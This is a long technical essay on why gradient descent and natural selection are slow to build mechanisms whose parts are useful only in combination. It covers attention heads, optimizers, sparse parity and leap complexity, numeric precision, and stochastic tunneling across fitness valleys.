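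The loss therefore falls in two stages. It starts near 1, with about half coming from the missing target and half from the random table the network produces. The random table fades first, which lowers the loss to about 0.5. The loss then plateaus while the two overlaps make each other grow faster, as *a* and *b* did, and finally drops toward zero. A network that learns just one list directly has no plateau, because the slope for each entry depends only on that entry's own error.

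Targets of higher rank need several pairs of lists. Each pair learns in a similar way but at a different time, so the S-curves blur together. In simulations with 100-entry lists, a plateau is still visible at rank 10. At rank 100 it disappears, because 100 random lists together cover every direction, so every part of the target produces a reasonable slope from the start. Sometimes two learned lists grow toward the same target, and then one appears to move away toward another.

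A larger network has more chances of starting with a useful combination of parts, and the best combination learns fastest. This matters most for mechanisms with many parts. If one set of six parts starts at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the time falls from 2,500 to 156. The table of times therefore overstates the time for a network that has many candidates for each part, by an amount that depends on the network.

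### An attention head with four matrices

A more realistic case is the attention head, a component of transformers that copies information from earlier words. It uses four matrices, or tables of weights. The query and key matrices multiply each other to determine which words the head copies from. The value and output matrices multiply each other to determine what it copies and how this affects later computation. The head is useless unless it copies the right information from the right word.

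In a simplified version of the problem, gradient descent trains an attention head to reproduce a target head, and the loss is low only if both halves are right. The gradient that moves the query matrix toward its target is then multiplied by a measure of how well the copying half matches its own target. At a random start this measure is close to zero, so the query matrix gets almost no useful gradient. If the measure is negative, the gradient pushes the query matrix in the wrong direction.

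A head with both halves reversed does exactly the same thing as the original, which makes wrong signs less serious. If both matches are negative, the two halves can grow toward the reversed solution. If one match is positive and the other negative, the halves first weaken each other, much as 0.1 and −0.09 did. In a simulation with rank-two matrices, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

This version leaves out softmax, the operation that turns a head's scores into weights that add up to one, and its loss is artificial. In a real model, a head's effect also depends on the layers around it, and a half-formed head might be useful for something else. The example shows that gradient descent can form four matrices that are useful only together, but not that real heads start out with so little to gain.

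### How the optimizer changes the wait

These times assume plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes, so a parameter with a consistently small slope still moves at nearly the normal speed. If the slopes were exact, each part in the product would move about one learning rate per step. Growing from 0.1 to 1 at a learning rate of 0.01 would take about 90 steps, whether the product had two parts or six.

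In theory, Adam's rescaling removes most of the exponential slowdown. It works only if the small slopes reliably point the right way, and sampling noise can hide them. Adam also can't help when the slopes are exactly zero, because there is nothing to rescale.

In small simulations of the table-learning task, a version of Adam mostly seemed to speed up the process when the targets were rank-one. At rank 100, it brought back a plateau that plain gradient descent did not have, possibly because Adam makes different lists learn at similar speeds, so more of them compete for the same target. These results come from only a few runs, without systematic measurements.

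Weight decay is also common and can have a more serious effect. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step to discourage large weights. In the table-learning task, this makes the random start fade faster. In the product of N equal parts, it subtracts λ*a* from each part's growth rate, where λ is the strength of the decay, so a small part grows only if *a*ᴺ⁻² is larger than λ.

Two parts of any small size keep growing if λ is below about 1. For four parts of size 0.1, λ must be below 0.01, and for six parts of that size, below 0.0001. Above that limit the parts shrink, even though the finished mechanism would reduce the loss. Weight decay acts like the energy a cell uses to make an enzyme that is not yet useful. It turns a nearly flat stretch of the loss into a slight uphill slope, so gradient descent fails for the same reason that strict selection does.

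### Building some parts first

The worst times in the table apply when no smaller group of parts is useful. If some of the parts are useful by themselves, the order of growth changes. For example, suppose a network has two outputs, *ab* and *abcd*, which should both equal 1, and all four parameters start at 0.1. Training on the first output makes *a* and *b* grow together. Once they are close to 1, the growth of *c* and *d* depends only on each other. *c* and *d* reach full size at a time of about 4.6, compared with 50 if the network is trained on only the second output.

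*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence in a small transformer. The model has one attention layer and predicts the next word in an artificial language in which each word depends only on the one before it. An embedding matrix turns words into lists of numbers, and an output matrix turns these lists into predictions. The query and key matrices control attention. All weights start very small, so the network begins near a saddle point at zero.

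The embedding and output matrices grow first because they can reduce the loss without attention, by making common words more likely. Near zero they follow the two-part equations, so they grow exponentially. The query and key matrices barely move during this stage. The slope for the query matrix is proportional to the key matrix and also contains the embedding matrix twice as a factor, so the equations for attention have no linear term at zero, and when all the weights are tiny, the slope is far smaller than the weights.

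The network then approaches a second saddle point, where the embedding and output matrices are fully grown but attention is still close to zero. There the equations for the query and key matrices do have a linear term, and each matrix grows in proportion to the other. The growth rate is proportional to the fourth power of the size of the embedding and output matrices, so finishing the first pair of parts allows the second pair to start. Attention first concentrates on the most common word. Later changes in the embeddings weaken this focus, and small differences between rare words then start a new cycle.

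Chen and colleagues derived these stages for smooth training with unlimited data and very small starting weights. They report the same stages in models they trained on two text collections, WikiText and TinyStories. The result supports the claim that gradient descent can build attention out of parts that multiply each other. But gradient descent does this partly by first building something simpler that is useful on its own, which is also how biologists usually explain the evolution of complex organs.

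In Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, several attention heads learn to find a word that carries a signal. All the heads quickly learn the average form of the signal, then stay near a saddle point until small differences between them grow large enough for each to specialize. When each word is represented by 10,000 numbers, the first phase ends at about time 1 and the heads begin to specialize at about time 10. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the count of numbers per word, as expected when small initial differences grow exponentially.

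Multiplying parts together can even help them learn. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that learn an attention matrix directly with networks that build it as the product of two smaller tables. Networks that learn the matrix directly can remain stuck in a state that contains no information about the target. When the two tables are copies of each other, their product is lopsided, and under mild conditions this pushes the network out of that state. When the tables are separate, as they normally are in transformers, the network escapes only if an early, fast phase of training breaks the symmetry.

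### Residual connections

Most deep networks now have residual connections, which make multiplication much less of a problem. In a plain network, each layer replaces its input with its result, so any layer that blocks a signal stops it completely. A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input instead. Attention layers in the transformers that Xu and colleagues describe have this form. If each layer is a single number *a*ᵢ, a plain layer multiplies the signal by *a*ᵢ, while a residual layer multiplies it by 1 + *a*ᵢ.

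For three residual layers, the product is

(1 + *a*₁)(1 + *a*₂)(1 + *a*₃) = 1 + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃.

Each part now appears by itself as well as in combination with the others. If the target is 2 and every *a*ᵢ is zero, each part has a full-strength slope, whereas the plain network would be stuck. With six layers, gradient descent from zero halves the error in about 0.08 time units, partly because the signal already passes through the network before training starts and the layers only have to adjust it.

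Learning from such a start can still be very slow, or stall, if the required change is large. Shamir's second theorem covers chains whose weights all start close to 1, as in a residual network, when the target has the opposite sign. At first every weight falls, since that reduces the error. But as the weights fall below 1, their product and the slopes become tiny, and the number of steps again grows exponentially with depth. Eventually one weight crosses zero and the others start to rise. If all the weights are exactly equal and the steps are small enough, they approach zero together and never cross it.

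Residual connections also do not remove multiplication from mechanisms that need it. Suppose layer 2 produces an intermediate result that is useful only to layer 9. The separate terms *a*₂ and *a*₉ in the expansion stand for what each layer can do alone, and here neither layer reduces the loss alone. Only the combined term *a*₂*a*₉ reduces it, so each part's slope is proportional to the other part, as in the *ab* example.

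Residual connections reduce the number of parts that have to work together. In a plain twelve-layer network, a signal that needs two particular layers also has to get through the other ten, so the useful output depends on a product of twelve factors. With residual connections, the other ten layers can pass the signal along unchanged, and the product has only two factors. If every factor starts at 0.1, the wait is 2.3 units of time with residual connections and about a billion without them.

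## Theory and tests: when a weak gradient is too weak to use

The waiting times for products of many parts are based on exact slopes. In real training, each slope is estimated from a random batch of examples, so noise can hide a small one. The amount of data, the precision of the arithmetic and the optimizer determine how small a slope can be and still guide training.

### A task where incomplete answers are worthless

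Researchers often study weak gradients with a task called sparse parity. Each example is a list of *n* random bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of *k* of them. The network has to learn which *k* bits matter. If the answer is x₁x₂x₃, knowing x₁ and x₂ doesn't help, because x₃ is equally likely to make the product +1 or −1. The same is true of any incomplete set, so sparse parity is a simplified version of the problem faced by the bacterium that needs all its enzymes at once.

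Gradient descent still has a slope to follow, because a neuron with arbitrary starting weights responds a little to every combination of bits. For example, a neuron might give 101 bits the same weight and be active only when at least 56 of them are +1. If training rewards the neuron for agreeing with the answer, the slope for each bit's weight is the average product of that bit and the answer, counting only the examples where the neuron is active.

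For x₁, the answer times the bit is x₂x₃, because x₁ times itself is always 1. The slope therefore measures how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with x₂x₃. For an irrelevant bit such as x₉, it measures the correlation with x₁x₂x₃x₉, which is weaker because the neuron's activity correlates less with products of more bits. The slope is 0.00242 for each of the three relevant bits and about 0.00005 in magnitude for the other 98.

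*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference the Fourier gap, because mathematicians call the correlations between a function and products of bits its Fourier coefficients. With *k* relevant bits out of *n*, the gap is roughly *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Making *n* ten times larger therefore makes the useful slope ten times smaller if three bits are relevant, and a hundred times smaller if five are.

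This matches the product equations, where each of six parts that started at 0.1 (1/√*n* when *n* is 100) had a slope of 0.00001. In the parity task, though, the slope also has to be distinguishable from a lot of irrelevant variation.

### How much data a faint slope needs

In the 101-bit case, each training example contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the slope. The neuron is active for about 16 percent of examples, so the noise from one example is typically about 0.4, compared with a signal of 0.00242. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise by √B, so the noise equals the signal when B is about (0.4/0.00242)², or 27,000.

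The examples can be spread over many small steps instead of put in one batch, because the noise also averages out over steps. After *t* steps with one example each and a learning rate of η, the signal has moved the weight by 0.00242η*t*, while the noise has moved it by about 0.4η√*t*. The signal grows faster and matches the noise after about 27,000 steps, or about 27 steps with batches of 1,000. The learning rate multiplies both amounts equally, so smaller steps don't reduce the number of examples needed.

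At that point the relevant weights don't stand out, because chance will have moved some of the 98 irrelevant weights further. The relevant bits would be fairly clear if the signal were four times as large as the noise, which takes 16 times as many examples, or about 440,000.

In general, the number of examples grows as *n*^(*k*−1), because it depends on the square of the slope. The estimates below are for 100 bits and leave out constant factors.

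| Relevant bits | Slope | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 10 billion |

So the smallest slope that training can use depends on the amount of data. With T examples, each used once, training can detect a steady slope as small as the noise from one example divided by √T. With ten trillion examples, it could detect a slope three million times smaller than that noise. By the same estimate, that would be enough to find only seven relevant bits among 100, or five among 1,000. More data therefore lets training find very few extra parts when no smaller group of them is useful.

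The estimate also assumes that the slope stays the same while the noise averages out, but changes in other parts of the network can alter the slope. Weight decay also limits how many steps the noise can average over. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 30,000, the effects of updates made much more than 30,000 steps ago have mostly faded. Sampling noise limits gradient descent somewhat as genetic drift limits selection, although engineers can reduce the noise by using larger batches.

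### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and his coauthors trained standard networks on parity tasks with up to 30 bits (*n*), of which up to four (*k*) were relevant, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. The networks learned the task in a number of steps that grew roughly as a power of *n*, with a larger exponent for larger *k*. The exponent also increased with *n*, so extrapolating from the small runs probably underestimates the steps needed for larger tasks.

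For most of a run, the loss barely moved and the network's predictions were no better than chance. Then performance improved abruptly. The network could have been changing at random until it found the right bits. Four relevant bits among 30 give only 27,405 possible sets, so a random search would also succeed fairly soon.

Barak and colleagues argue against this explanation. The weights moved farther from their starting values during the plateau, so progress was measurable before the loss fell. In their theoretical analysis, gradient descent gradually amplifies the Fourier gap until the relevant weights are large enough to affect the answers. This agrees with the product equations, in which the parts grew steadily while their product was still too small to matter.

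They also describe a case where training a network layer by layer fails but training all the layers together succeeds. This is evidence that joint training can matter for more than speed. But layer-by-layer training normally finishes each layer before starting the next, so the early layers can't adapt to the later ones. In the *ab* example, taking turns worked because each part was updated repeatedly. The failure is therefore evidence against training the parts in strict sequence, but weaker evidence that they must change in the same step.

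### Staircases and leaps

Parity becomes much easier if the answer also depends on smaller groups of the same bits. Compare two targets:

x₁x₂x₃
x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three bits, but the second is a "staircase", in which each term adds one bit to the term before. The first term alone gives the weight on x₁ a large slope. Once that weight has grown, the second term becomes easier to learn, because its contribution to the slope for x₂ increases as the neuron's activity depends more strongly on x₁. In the 101-bit neuron this contribution starts at about 0.024, and it would be 0.5 if the neuron depended only on x₁. Growth in the weight on x₂ then helps the weight on x₃ grow in the same way.

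Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the largest gap in such a staircase. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from random examples.) For targets made of bits, their measure, leap complexity, works as follows:

1. Write the target as a sum of products of bits, and put the products in some order.
2. For each product, count the bits that have not appeared in any earlier one.
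3. Note the largest count.
4. Choose the order that makes the largest count as small as possible. That count is the leap.

The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ adds one new bit, then two, then three, so its leap is 3. The full staircase has a leap of 1, and a single product of *k* bits has a leap of *k*.

For a target with leap L, Abbe and his coauthors conjecture that the number of steps, with one new example per step, grows as

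*n*^max(L−1, 1),

apart from logarithmic factors and the accuracy required. The total computation grows as *n*^max(L, 2), because each step also has to compute slopes for the weights on all *n* inputs. With 100 bits and constant factors left out, x₁x₂x₃ takes about 10,000 steps and its staircase about 100.

The difference is much larger for bigger products. A product of six bits takes about 10 billion steps by this formula. If the target also includes the product of the first three bits, this halfway stage reduces the leap from 6 to 3 and the number of steps to about 10,000, a million times fewer.

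Leap complexity gives a fairly exact answer to whether every stage must be useful. They don't all have to be, because gradient descent can add several parts between one useful stage and the next. But each further part in the largest leap multiplies the number of steps by about *n*, so larger leaps quickly become impractical.

Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs, using a target whose terms multiplied the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The leaps, or the number of new bits in each term, were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The first term took roughly *n* steps, the next two about *n*³ each and the last about *n*⁴. The network could learn the product of 14 bits because it had already found nine of them.

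The general formula is still a conjecture, and it excludes a small set of special targets whose coefficients happen to be unfavourable. The proof covers a narrower class of targets, with bell-curve inputs instead of bits. It assumes a two-layer network in which one layer is trained before the other and the size of the weights is limited, although the experiments worked without these changes to training. It also assumes that each example is used only once. Abbe and his coauthors conjecture that repeated passes over the same data could reduce the number of examples to about *n*^(L/2) when L is at least 2. For six bits among 100, that would be a million examples instead of 10 billion.

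Leaps also appear in tasks that don't look like parity. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the target is the sum of two rectified linear units, each responding to a different direction in the input. The direction halfway between them has a leap of 1, while the direction that separates them has a leap of 2 and a weaker signal. Training therefore finds the average of the two first, much as the attention heads did before they specialized, and separates them later. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the general account of learning in stages to convolutional and attention networks, where training finds solutions that need few units before those that need more.

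Large leaps should be less common in natural data than in parity tasks, but the theory doesn't show how much less common. It assumes independent inputs, which makes it easy to construct a product that can't be predicted at all from only some of its factors. Words in a text or pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so part of a pattern usually predicts something about the rest.

### A limit on learning from averages

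A result about "statistical queries" suggests that using the gradient more cleverly would not avoid the difficulty of a large leap. The result concerns a learner that never sees individual examples. It can get the average of any quantity over the data, such as how often x₄ agrees with the answer, but only to within some margin of error. A gradient is a list of such averages.

If six of 100 bits are relevant, there are about 1.19 billion possible sets of relevant bits. Because the products for different sets are uncorrelated, at most a million sets can change the result of a given question by more than a margin of error of 0.001. All the others would produce the same uninformative result. The learner therefore needs roughly 1,190 questions to cover every set, or about 119,000 if the margin is 0.01.

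An average accurate to within 0.001 needs about a million examples per question, and one accurate to within 0.01 needs about 10,000. In both cases, the number of questions times the number of examples per question is about 1.2 billion, roughly the number of sets that a learner would have to check one by one.

This result is rather damaging to the argument about joint changes. When no smaller group of parts is useful, gradient descent needs about as much work as blind trial and error over all the combinations. Computing a direction for every parameter gives it a huge advantage when the signal is strong, but very little when it is this weak.

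About 40 examples would usually contain enough information to rule out every wrong set. Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation, can find the right set quickly from slightly more than 100 examples. It works because it uses the exact relations between individual examples, which disappear in noisy averages.

Networks also train on individual examples, at least in small batches, so the query bound does not strictly apply to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point and adds that a bound for a real training method requires further proof that noisy averages could reproduce the method's behavior. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, describe problems where the query bound is too pessimistic. One is parity, which an artificial network designed by earlier researchers learns efficiently with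 SGD.

Barzilai and Shamir close part of this gap by proving a bound for ordinary SGD without the usual simplifications. They study targets that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. If the useful slope is weak compared with the noise, the first layer's weights move almost as they would in a random walk. A random walk is equally likely to go in any direction, so the weights' alignment with any one relevant direction stays at about 1/√*n* for a long time.

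For a broad set of networks, Barzilai and Shamir prove that the number of examples must grow at least as *n*^max(*k*−1, 1), apart from logarithmic factors, where *k* is the "information exponent", a measure of how faint the target's signal is at the start. Abbe and his coauthors found the same growth. The proof uses one example per step, but Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps, not the number of examples. The proof also assumes that rare, extreme slopes don't dominate training, which is why specially designed networks can escape the bound.

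A larger network also gets more questions answered, because each neuron contributes its own slopes. Many neurons in a network can be near copies, so *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) counts only neurons whose activities differ substantially. It uses the query bound to derive a minimum number of such neurons at the start of training, with sparse parity as its main example. A wider network can partly make up for less precision or less training time.

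The easiest solution is to change the task so that intermediate results count. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a chain of parity problems, each involving at most three bits. If the training supplies the earlier steps of the solution, the model has to learn only the next parity. The model can then learn the solution in several small steps instead of one large one, but the person who designs the training has to know the intermediate steps.

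### Steps too small for the computer

Rounding can also make a slope useless. Computers store a weight with a limited number of digits, so an update smaller than half the distance to the next available number has no effect. In bfloat16, a compact format common in AI hardware, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again, so a thousand such updates leave the weight at 1 instead of raising it to 2.

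The number format and the learning rate together determine whether a faint mechanism can grow. The table shows the first update under plain gradient descent for the same six parts, which each start at 0.1 with a slope of 0.00001.

| Learning rate | Update | Smallest update that counts in bfloat16 | Smallest update that counts in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | about 0.00024 | about 0.000000004 |
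| 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | about 0.00024 | about 0.000000004 |

With the larger learning rate, the parts grow in 32-bit arithmetic but do not change at all in bfloat16. With the smaller learning rate, they do not change in either format. The discarded updates do not average out as noise does, because the computer discards the same small update every time.

Engineers often avoid this problem by running most of the calculations in a compact format but keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate. They can also round up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. Slopes can be lost even before the update, because the float16 format rounds positive numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero. Engineers can keep many slopes above that limit by multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing the slopes, then dividing the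 slopes by the same constant.

Noise can even help overcome rounding. If the random part of an update is large enough to move the weight to neighboring numbers that the computer can store, a small, steady slope makes it move slightly more often in the right direction. Rounding is still a limit, but in a well-designed training run the noise in the slopes usually matters more.

### What Adam can enlarge

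Adam can rescue some of these small updates, because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent slopes. In full, the step is

learning rate × average slope / (√average squared slope + ε),

where both averages run over recent steps and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the six-part product, a learning rate of 0.0001 gives an update of about 0.0001 instead of 0.000000001, which is easily large enough for 32-bit arithmetic.

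Noise changes this, because it averages toward zero in the numerator of Adam's update but not in the denominator. If the noise is ten times as large as the steady slope, the parameter's average progress per step is about a tenth of the learning rate. For the 101-bit parity neuron with one example per step, the noise is 165 times the slope, and the average progress is about 0.6 percent of the learning rate. The parameter also moves back and forth at random. Adam scales the slope and the noise by the same amount, so the number of examples needed to tell them apart stays the same.

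The constant ε, commonly set to 0.00000001, also limits how weak a gradient can be and still be useful. Even a perfectly steady gradient, if it is a hundred times smaller than ε, moves its parameter by only about one percent of the learning rate each step.

Whether Adam helps therefore depends on why a slope is small. In the *ab* network, a tiny *b* shrinks the slope for *a* and the effect of random errors in the training answers by the same proportion, so Adam can undo the shrinkage almost completely. In the parity task, the useful slope shrinks as the number of relevant bits grows, but the noise from irrelevant combinations of bits stays about the same, so Adam can't recover the signal.

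Sign-SGD, a simpler relative of Adam, ignores the size of each slope and moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the slope's sign to choose the direction. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Kou and colleagues showed in 2024 that a method of this kind can learn a parity of *k* bits in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but each batch must contain about *n*^(*k*−1) examples. Rescaling therefore removes nearly all of the extra steps but not the need for large amounts of data.

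### Making all directions move equally fast

Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately, but a faint signal may be spread over many parameters. If those parameters also carry a strong signal, their slopes are all large, and Adam has no small slope to enlarge. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) proposes rescaling patterns of change across many parameters instead.

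Egalitarian Gradient Descent splits a layer's table of slopes into separate directions using a standard technique, singular value decomposition. Each direction is a joint change to many weights and has its own strength. The method keeps the directions but sets every strength to 1. If one direction has a strength of 1 and another 0.001, ordinary gradient descent moves a thousand times faster along the first, while Egalitarian Gradient Descent moves equally fast along both.

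This is closer to the idea in the original forum comment, because the method bases each weight's change partly on the slopes of the other weights. But it only changes the relative speed of patterns already in the gradient. It doesn't test whether a combination of changes would work, and where every slope is zero it has no directions to equalize.

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob tested the method on sparse parity with 2 relevant bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. They also tested it on modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 79, 97 or 127. Trained networks are known to solve this task with multi-part circuits that can be identified. The networks had two layers, and those learning modular addition were trained on half of all possible pairs.

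With ordinary SGD, performance on new examples stayed poor for a long time and then rose abruptly, whereas with the egalitarian version it rose after only a few passes through the training data. A simpler version that only rescaled the columns of the table also shortened the plateau on modular addition. These results suggest that much of the plateau came from uneven speeds along different directions, and that a useful signal was available long before ordinary gradient descent used it effectively.

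The plateau here is in test accuracy. The network already does well on its training examples but takes much longer to get new ones right, a pattern called grokking. In the product equations, the training loss itself barely falls during a plateau. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob compare their method with ordinary SGD, not Adam, so the results don't show how much it would add to the optimizers that engineers already use. The decomposition takes extra computation, which they limit by switching back to ordinary SGD once the network generalizes.

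Equalizing the directions can enlarge noise as well as signal, because it also gives a strength of 1 to directions that come only from the random choice of examples. The parity tests were a mild test of this problem, with between 79,800 and 230,300 possible sets of relevant bits, compared with 1.19 billion for six bits among 100. The query bound applies to any way of processing noisy averages, so there is no reason to expect that rescaling them would solve the larger problem with little computation.

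## Population genetics: when evolution needs every mutation to pay

The original forum comment assumed that each mutation must be useful by itself before another can build on it. Real populations follow that rule more or less closely depending on their size, their mutation rate and genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is.

### The strict picture

Yudkowsky sets out the rule in his 2007 post *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. In his account, a complex adaptation starts with variant A, which is useful by itself and takes about a thousand generations to spread through the population. Only then can variant B, which depends on A, begin to spread. An improved version of A follows, and after several million years the species has a new complex adaptation.

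The post gives two standard formulas. A mutation with selection coefficient *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of reaching fixation, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/*s* generations to spread through a population of N. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of fixation and, if it succeeds, needs about 768 generations in a population of 100,000.

Yudkowsky then supposes that B gives a 5 percent advantage to organisms that have A and none to the rest. While only 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent, and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent instead of the 10 percent it would be if every organism had A. "Only then" is slightly too strong, because selection favors B even while A is rare, and B's advantage grows as A spreads. The example also makes A useful from the start, so it leaves out the harder case of two parts that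 are both useless alone.

The strict picture is accurate when selection is strong compared with drift and useful mutations are rare. Population geneticists call this regime "strong selection, weak mutation" and associate it with John Gillespie, who developed much of its theory. In Yudkowsky's population of 100,000, successful mutations must arrive less often than once every 768 generations to avoid overlapping. Since 6 percent succeed, useful mutations of that size must appear less often than once in about 46 generations, or 4.6 million births.

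### Advantages too small for selection

The two-part product can also describe fitness. Suppose an organism's fitness is 1 + 0.1*ab*, where *a* and *b* measure how well two parts work on a scale from 0 to 1. The complete mechanism raises fitness by 10 percent. If *b* is 0.01, a mutation that raises *a* by 0.01 gives an advantage of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Even a mutation with no effect has one chance in N of reaching fixation, because in the long run all living members of an asexual population descend from a single individual, and each of the N is equally likely to be that ancestor. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, use a standard formula for useful mutations, which for small *s* is approximately

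chance of fixation = *s* / (1 − exp(−N*s*)).

In a population of 10,000, the formula gives our mutation a 1.05 in 10,000 chance of spreading through the population, only 5 percent better than a mutation that does nothing. In a population of 10 million, it is a hundred times more likely to spread than one that does nothing. As a rule, when a mutation's advantage is much smaller than 1/N, whether it spreads depends mostly on drift.

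The process is slow even in the larger population, where selection outweighs drift. There, 99,999 out of 100,000 such mutations still die out, and a successful one takes about 3.2 million generations to spread. Starting with both parts at 0.01 and using a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent brought their product past one half in about 46 steps.

Selection can sometimes favor a large mutation in one part even when the other part is very weak. If a single mutation raised *a* from 0 to 1 while *b* was still 0.01, its advantage would be 0.001, enough for selection to favor it even in a population of 10,000. An enzyme's weak side activity could provide this small *b* for another enzyme. But if *b* is exactly zero, no change in *a* helps, however large.

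### Crossing a gap by chance

In the bacterium example, enzyme A left fitness unchanged or slightly lower until the bacterium also had enzyme B. Intermediates that are less fit than both the start and the end of a path form a fitness valley. If the intermediates are harmless, the gap is flat instead. A population can cross either one by two routes.

In the first route, sequential fixation, A spreads to the whole population by chance. B then arises and spreads because it is useful. In the second route, stochastic tunneling, B arises in a carrier of A while A is still a minority variant that would otherwise eventually die out. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied this second route in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* as a model of how cells accumulate mutations on the way to cancer.

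To see how long tunneling takes, consider an asexual population of a million. Each needed mutation occurs in one birth in 100 million, A is harmless alone, and the pair is worth 1 percent. The calculation, which follows Weissman and his coauthors, has four steps:

1. A arises somewhere in the population about once every 100 generations.
2. Most new families of A carriers soon die out. About one in T lasts for T generations, and such a family grows to about T members, so it produces roughly T × T births.
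3. B must arise in one of these births and then survive its own early risk of extinction. B has one chance in 100 million of arising and one in 100 of surviving, so the family needs about 10 billion births. That requires T to be about 100,000.
4. Only one family in 100,000 lasts that long. At one new family per 100 generations, the wait is about 10 million generations.

In general, the wait is approximately

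1 / (N*μ*₀ √(*μ*₁*s*)),

where *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the rates of the first and second mutations. The successful family of A carriers reaches about a tenth of the population in this example, so A never comes close to fixation before B appears.

The formula applies when N is well above 1/√(*μ*₁*s*), which is 100,000 here, so that B usually arises before A can drift to fixation. N must also be below 1/*μ*₀, which is 100 million here, or several promising families will exist at once. *Tunneling in Spatial Moran Models* gives a similar range for the time until the first individual with both mutations appears. Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues extended the analysis to higher mutation rates in *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (2013).

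The estimate of 10 million generations is right to within a small factor, which depends on the model. Weissman and his coauthors give a useful mutation a survival chance of about *s*, while Yudkowsky gives it 2*s*, because their models differ in how much the number of offspring varies by chance. According to *The rate of multi-step evolution in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations* (2011), earlier work on tunneling mostly used the Moran model, in which individuals die and reproduce one at a time. The Wright–Fisher model replaces the whole population each generation and has less random variation, which cuts the wait in this example to about 5 million generations. The wait also falls by half if B can come first just as well as A.

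A single mutation with a 1 percent advantage would take about 10,000 generations to arise and survive in this population, or 5,000 under the 2*s* rule, and another 2,763 to spread. Requiring a useless first step makes the process roughly a thousand times slower. If both mutations had to occur in the same birth, the wait would be about a trillion generations. Tunneling is 100,000 times faster than that because the bacteria that inherit A keep providing new chances for B to occur.

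Ten million generations take about 250 million years in a species with 25-year generations, and about 2,700 years in microbes that divide ten times a day.

### Harmful first steps and population size

A disadvantage of *δ* to each carrier of A makes little difference unless *δ* is well above 2√(*μ*₁*s*), which is 0.00002 in this example. A disadvantage of 0.00001 raises the wait from 10 million to about 16 million generations, even though selection in a population of a million is strong enough to act on it. The effect is small because the family of A carriers doesn't last long enough for so slight a disadvantage to add up.

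By the same reasoning, Weissman and his coauthors point out that a slightly beneficial intermediate behaves like a neutral one if its advantage is below about √(*μ*₁*s*). Each mutation then increases fitness, but the first one's benefit has almost no effect on how the population acquires the pair.

A larger cost slows tunneling in direct proportion. The formula becomes

*δ* / (N*μ*₀*μ*₁*s*),

which gives a billion generations for a cost of 0.1 percent. The table applies the theory to several population sizes, with the mutation rates and final benefit as before.

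| Population size | Generations if A is harmless | Generations if A costs 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 million | 180 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 70 billion |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 100 million | 130,000 | 10 million |

In a population of 1,000, drift can carry the harmful variant, A, to fixation almost as easily as a harmless one. At 10,000, selection removes A before it can spread, and there are too few births for B to arise before A disappears. Larger populations produce enough carriers of A that B arises in one of them despite selection against A.

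*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* reaches a related conclusion about populations that could either improve directly or cross a fitness valley to something better. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate improvement, even if it leads to a dead end. The requirement that each step increase fitness is therefore strictest at intermediate population sizes.

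Dividing a population can also help it cross a fitness valley. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, modeled groups that exchange occasional migrants. Under the right conditions, the whole population crosses as quickly as its fastest group. Division gives a significant gain in speed only if the groups are small enough to cross by sequential fixation.

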